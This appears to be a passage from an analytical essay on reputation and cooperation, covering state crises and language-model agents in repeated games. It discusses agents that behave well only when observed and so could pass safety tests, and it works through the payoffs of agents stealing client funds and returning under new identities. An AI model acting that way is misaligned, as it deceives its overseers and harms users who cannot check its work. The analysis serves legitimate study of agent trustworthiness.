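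| Chance of another round (δ) | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed on the correct side of the threshold, while GPT-4o mini's rose. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of partners changed after each phase as successful strategies multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. At δ = 0.25, the only survivors were Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. Gemini therefore met more and more defectors, and defecting against them is right at any δ. A fixed set of scripted partners would remove this problem.

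### When conceding is the right choice

In a crisis, a government should weigh what it would lose by fighting now against the harm from later challenges that conceding would invite. Suppose fighting would leave it 10 points worse off than conceding, counting whatever is in dispute. Four rivals could each make a later challenge that would do 8 points of harm. If conceding makes each rival 40 percentage points more likely to challenge it, conceding adds 4 × 0.4 × 8 = 12.8 points of expected harm. This is more than the 10 points it would lose by fighting, so the government should fight.

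This assumes that every rival learns the same lesson, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that reputations carry over unevenly between kinds of dispute. Suppose only one of the four rivals has a similar dispute, and the other three become only 10 percentage points more likely to challenge the government. The expected harm is then 3.2 + 2.4 = 5.6, and the government should concede.

Fighting can also invite challenges. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) adds limited resources to the chain-store model. A government faces two challengers in turn, each over something worth 10, and both sides lose 6 in any fight. If the government fights, it wins the 10 if it is strong and nothing if it is weak. Challengers think there is a 70% chance that it is strong. The table gives the government's total from both disputes.

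| | Fights the first challenger | Concedes to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, and fighting doesn't weaken it | 14 | 4 |
| Weak, and fighting doesn't weaken it | 4 | 0 |
| Strong, but a first fight halves what it can win in a second | 4 | 10 |
| Weak, with the same loss of resources | −6 | 10 |

If fighting uses up nothing, the usual logic applies and even a weak government should fight to look strong. If a first fight halves what the government can win in a second, it would win only 5 and lose 6 by fighting again. The second challenger knows that even a strong government wouldn't fight again, so it makes its demand and the government concedes. A strong government that concedes to the first challenger would still gain by fighting the second, which deters the second challenger. Since strong governments also concede at first, conceding doesn't reveal that a government is weak.

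Treisman argues that Britain slowed the breakup of its empire by conceding selectively, while Spain under Philip IV sped up its own decline by fighting for its reputation regardless of the losses. His model can also help judge when a retreat should affect other disputes. Margaret Thatcher thought that failing to defend the Falklands might lead to similar challenges in Gibraltar and Belize. Treisman finds this reasonable because the stakes were probably similar. He is less convinced by Ronald Reagan's claim that American credibility around the world depended on defeating the Sandinistas in Nicaragua.

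A government may need a reputation for restraint as well as resolve. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro point out that a threat works only if the target believes it will be left alone once it complies. Greater power makes threats more believable but this assurance less so, which is why powerful states need a reputation for restraint. Fighting on after an opponent has given way could therefore make the next opponent less willing to give way.

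An experimenter could give a model both versions of the four-rival problem. A calibrated model would fight in the first and concede in the second, while one that treated any retreat as a disaster would fight in both.

### Who bears an agent's reputation

These calculations assume that whoever defects also suffers the consequences. With model agents, whether this holds depends on what observers attach the record to. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent built from it by adding instructions and tools, and the running instance. One such agent can run as thousands of instances at once.

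| Bearer of the record | Effect on the value of the reputation |
|---|---|
| One running instance | Worth nothing if the instance shuts down after the job |
| All copies of an agent | One report harms every copy |
| A model version | Lasts until the developer replaces the version |
| The firm that deploys the agent | Lasts longest, but the firm bears the loss |

Sharing a record among copies can change whether they should cooperate. Suppose 100 copies face the same choice at δ = 0.8, each defection has a 1% chance of coming to light, and everyone who hears of a defection responds to it. With separate records, a copy that defects gains 2 points and has an expected reputational loss of 0.08, so it should defect. With a shared record, a report about one copy counts against them all. The copies run the same model on the same prompt, so they will probably make the same choice. If they all defect,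 there is a 63% chance that at least one gets caught. Each copy's expected loss is then 5.1 points, which exceeds the gain of 2, so they should all cooperate.

Affonso's results give observers some reason to judge a model by its developer, but versions from the same developer can differ sharply, so observers should give the old version's record only partial weight when judging a new one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving agents verifiable identifiers and checking their credentials again when the underlying model changes.

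In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that tying each action to a responsible human is necessary but not enough, because people can't fully control what their agents do. Penalties also have to fall on something with stable goals that will change its behavior in response. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would own the money and computing power its agents need, so the agents would have a reason to avoid behavior that lost those resources. The proposal is about legal liability, but a bad reputation could have a similar effect if it made the company lose business. This depends on the agents caring about the company's future, and a short-lived instance may not.

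The identity that carries a reputation also has to be hard to replace. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents that can abandon a bad reputation and start again. A good reputation brings in more business, but it also gives the agent more to steal. In a simplified example, an agent handles $1,000 of customers' money each round for a 5% fee and could run off with half of it. Stealing gains $450 more than honest work would earn that round. At δ = 0.9, the agent can expect nine more rounds of fees, also worth $450, so the two choices pay the same if nobody will ever trust it again. But if it can return under a new name and attract $200 a round, it loses only $360 in fees, and stealing pays more unless the new identity costs at least $90.

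Doubling the business doubles both the fees and the amount the agent could steal, so growth doesn't make the agent safer. A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats does help. If the deposit is 30% of the money it handles, stealing gains $150 instead of $450. But tying up money also makes honest work less profitable.

Public registries don't solve this by themselves. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for registering agents and leaving feedback about them, had received about 530,000 registrations and 506,000 pieces of feedback by September 2026, according to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025). Because both are cheap and open to anyone, the survey concludes that the existence of a record doesn't make it meaningful.

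A model may also have its own view of who bears a reputation. Perrault and Wilder note that repeated dealings may not sustain cooperation if agents don't care about the reputation of their continuations. GPT Sol 5.6 treated a "continuation" very differently from an identical "fork". A calibration test should therefore state who will carry the record and whose points the agent should maximize.

### Behaving well when nobody is watching

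Calibration measures whether an agent understands what a reputation is worth to it, not whether others can rely on the agent. An agent that defects whenever it can't be found out counts as calibrated, but few people would trust it with their money.

There is a strong case for preferring agents that behave the same with or without an audience. People use agents for work they don't have time to check, so much of what an agent does will have no audience. Safety tests are a kind of audience, so an agent that behaves well only when watched could pass them all.

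Claude Fable 5 seemed to behave like this in Malenfant's experiment. It helped in 98% of the decisions where helping lowered its own reward, even though it correctly answered every question about which choice gave it more reward. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized protecting the other agent. But in a fuller version of the game without scripted partners, Fable helped 56% of the time when helping was free and only 6% when it carried a fee of 0.15. Behavior that looks unconditional in one setting may therefore depend on something the experimenter hasn't varied.

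Unconditional cooperation also attracts exploiters. At δ = 0.25, GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament. In a match expected to last five rounds, an agent that always cooperates gets 0 points against an opponent that always defects, but would get 5 if it always defected too.

An agent that ignores its audience can still respond to its partner. Tit-for-tat plays the same way in public and in private, and it loses only 1 point to a constant defector, in the first round. That doesn't help with strangers whose records the agent can't see. An agent that cooperates with them on principle gives up 1 or 2 points each time, depending on what the stranger does. For many users, this loss would be worth accepting to avoid having to check the agent's work, and enforceable contracts could reduce it. Users who can't check the agent's work should look at its private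 behavior first, and treat a large gap between its public and private behavior as a warning even if the gap matches the formula.

### Training agents to respond to incentives

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested whether training can make a model more sensitive to payoffs. They started with GPT-4o, which hardly responded to changes in payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, it returned a partner's cooperation 90% to 100% of the time across six sets of payoffs. People did so 15% to 50% of the time, and generally more often when cooperation paid more. Prompting GPT-4o to be self-interested didn't make it consistently sensitive to payoffs.

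Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples from this one game. The selfish version learned to maximize its own payoff. The moral version learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if its partner acted the same way.

Both versions changed a great deal. After a partner cooperated, the selfish version always defected, which is right for a selfish player. The moral version usually cooperated, but did so only 32% of the time when the payoffs made mutual cooperation least attractive. When it moved first, the selfish version always cooperated, even though its stated beliefs about its partner implied that defecting would earn more. Lu and colleagues suspect that cooperation was the right first move in too many of the training examples.

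The training carried over less well to other games. In an ultimatum game, the selfish version could accept an unequal offer or reject it and get 10 points. It always accepted 40 points but never 15, although 15 is more than 10. The original GPT-4o had accepted 15 about half the time. Training therefore made the model more sensitive to the size of the offer, and this lost it points. A reputation test should include games that the model didn't train on to check for this.

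Training can be very precise within one kind of choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular attitude to risk. The target score was 0.0045, and the trained model scored 0.00456 on choices it hadn't seen before. But those choices were the same kind as the ones in training, and neither study varied whether anyone would see what the model chose.

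Moral training might also produce agents that ignore the audience. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, if the partner cooperates with probability p, the moral version's weights make cooperating worth 1.5p + 1.5 and defecting worth 2p + 1. Neither value depends on whether anyone is watching, and cooperating is better unless the partner is certain to cooperate, when the two are equal. But the rule also favors cooperating with a partner who is certain to defect, which leaves the agent open to exploitation. The trained model avoided this when it could see its partner's move first, cooperating only 6% of the time after a defection.
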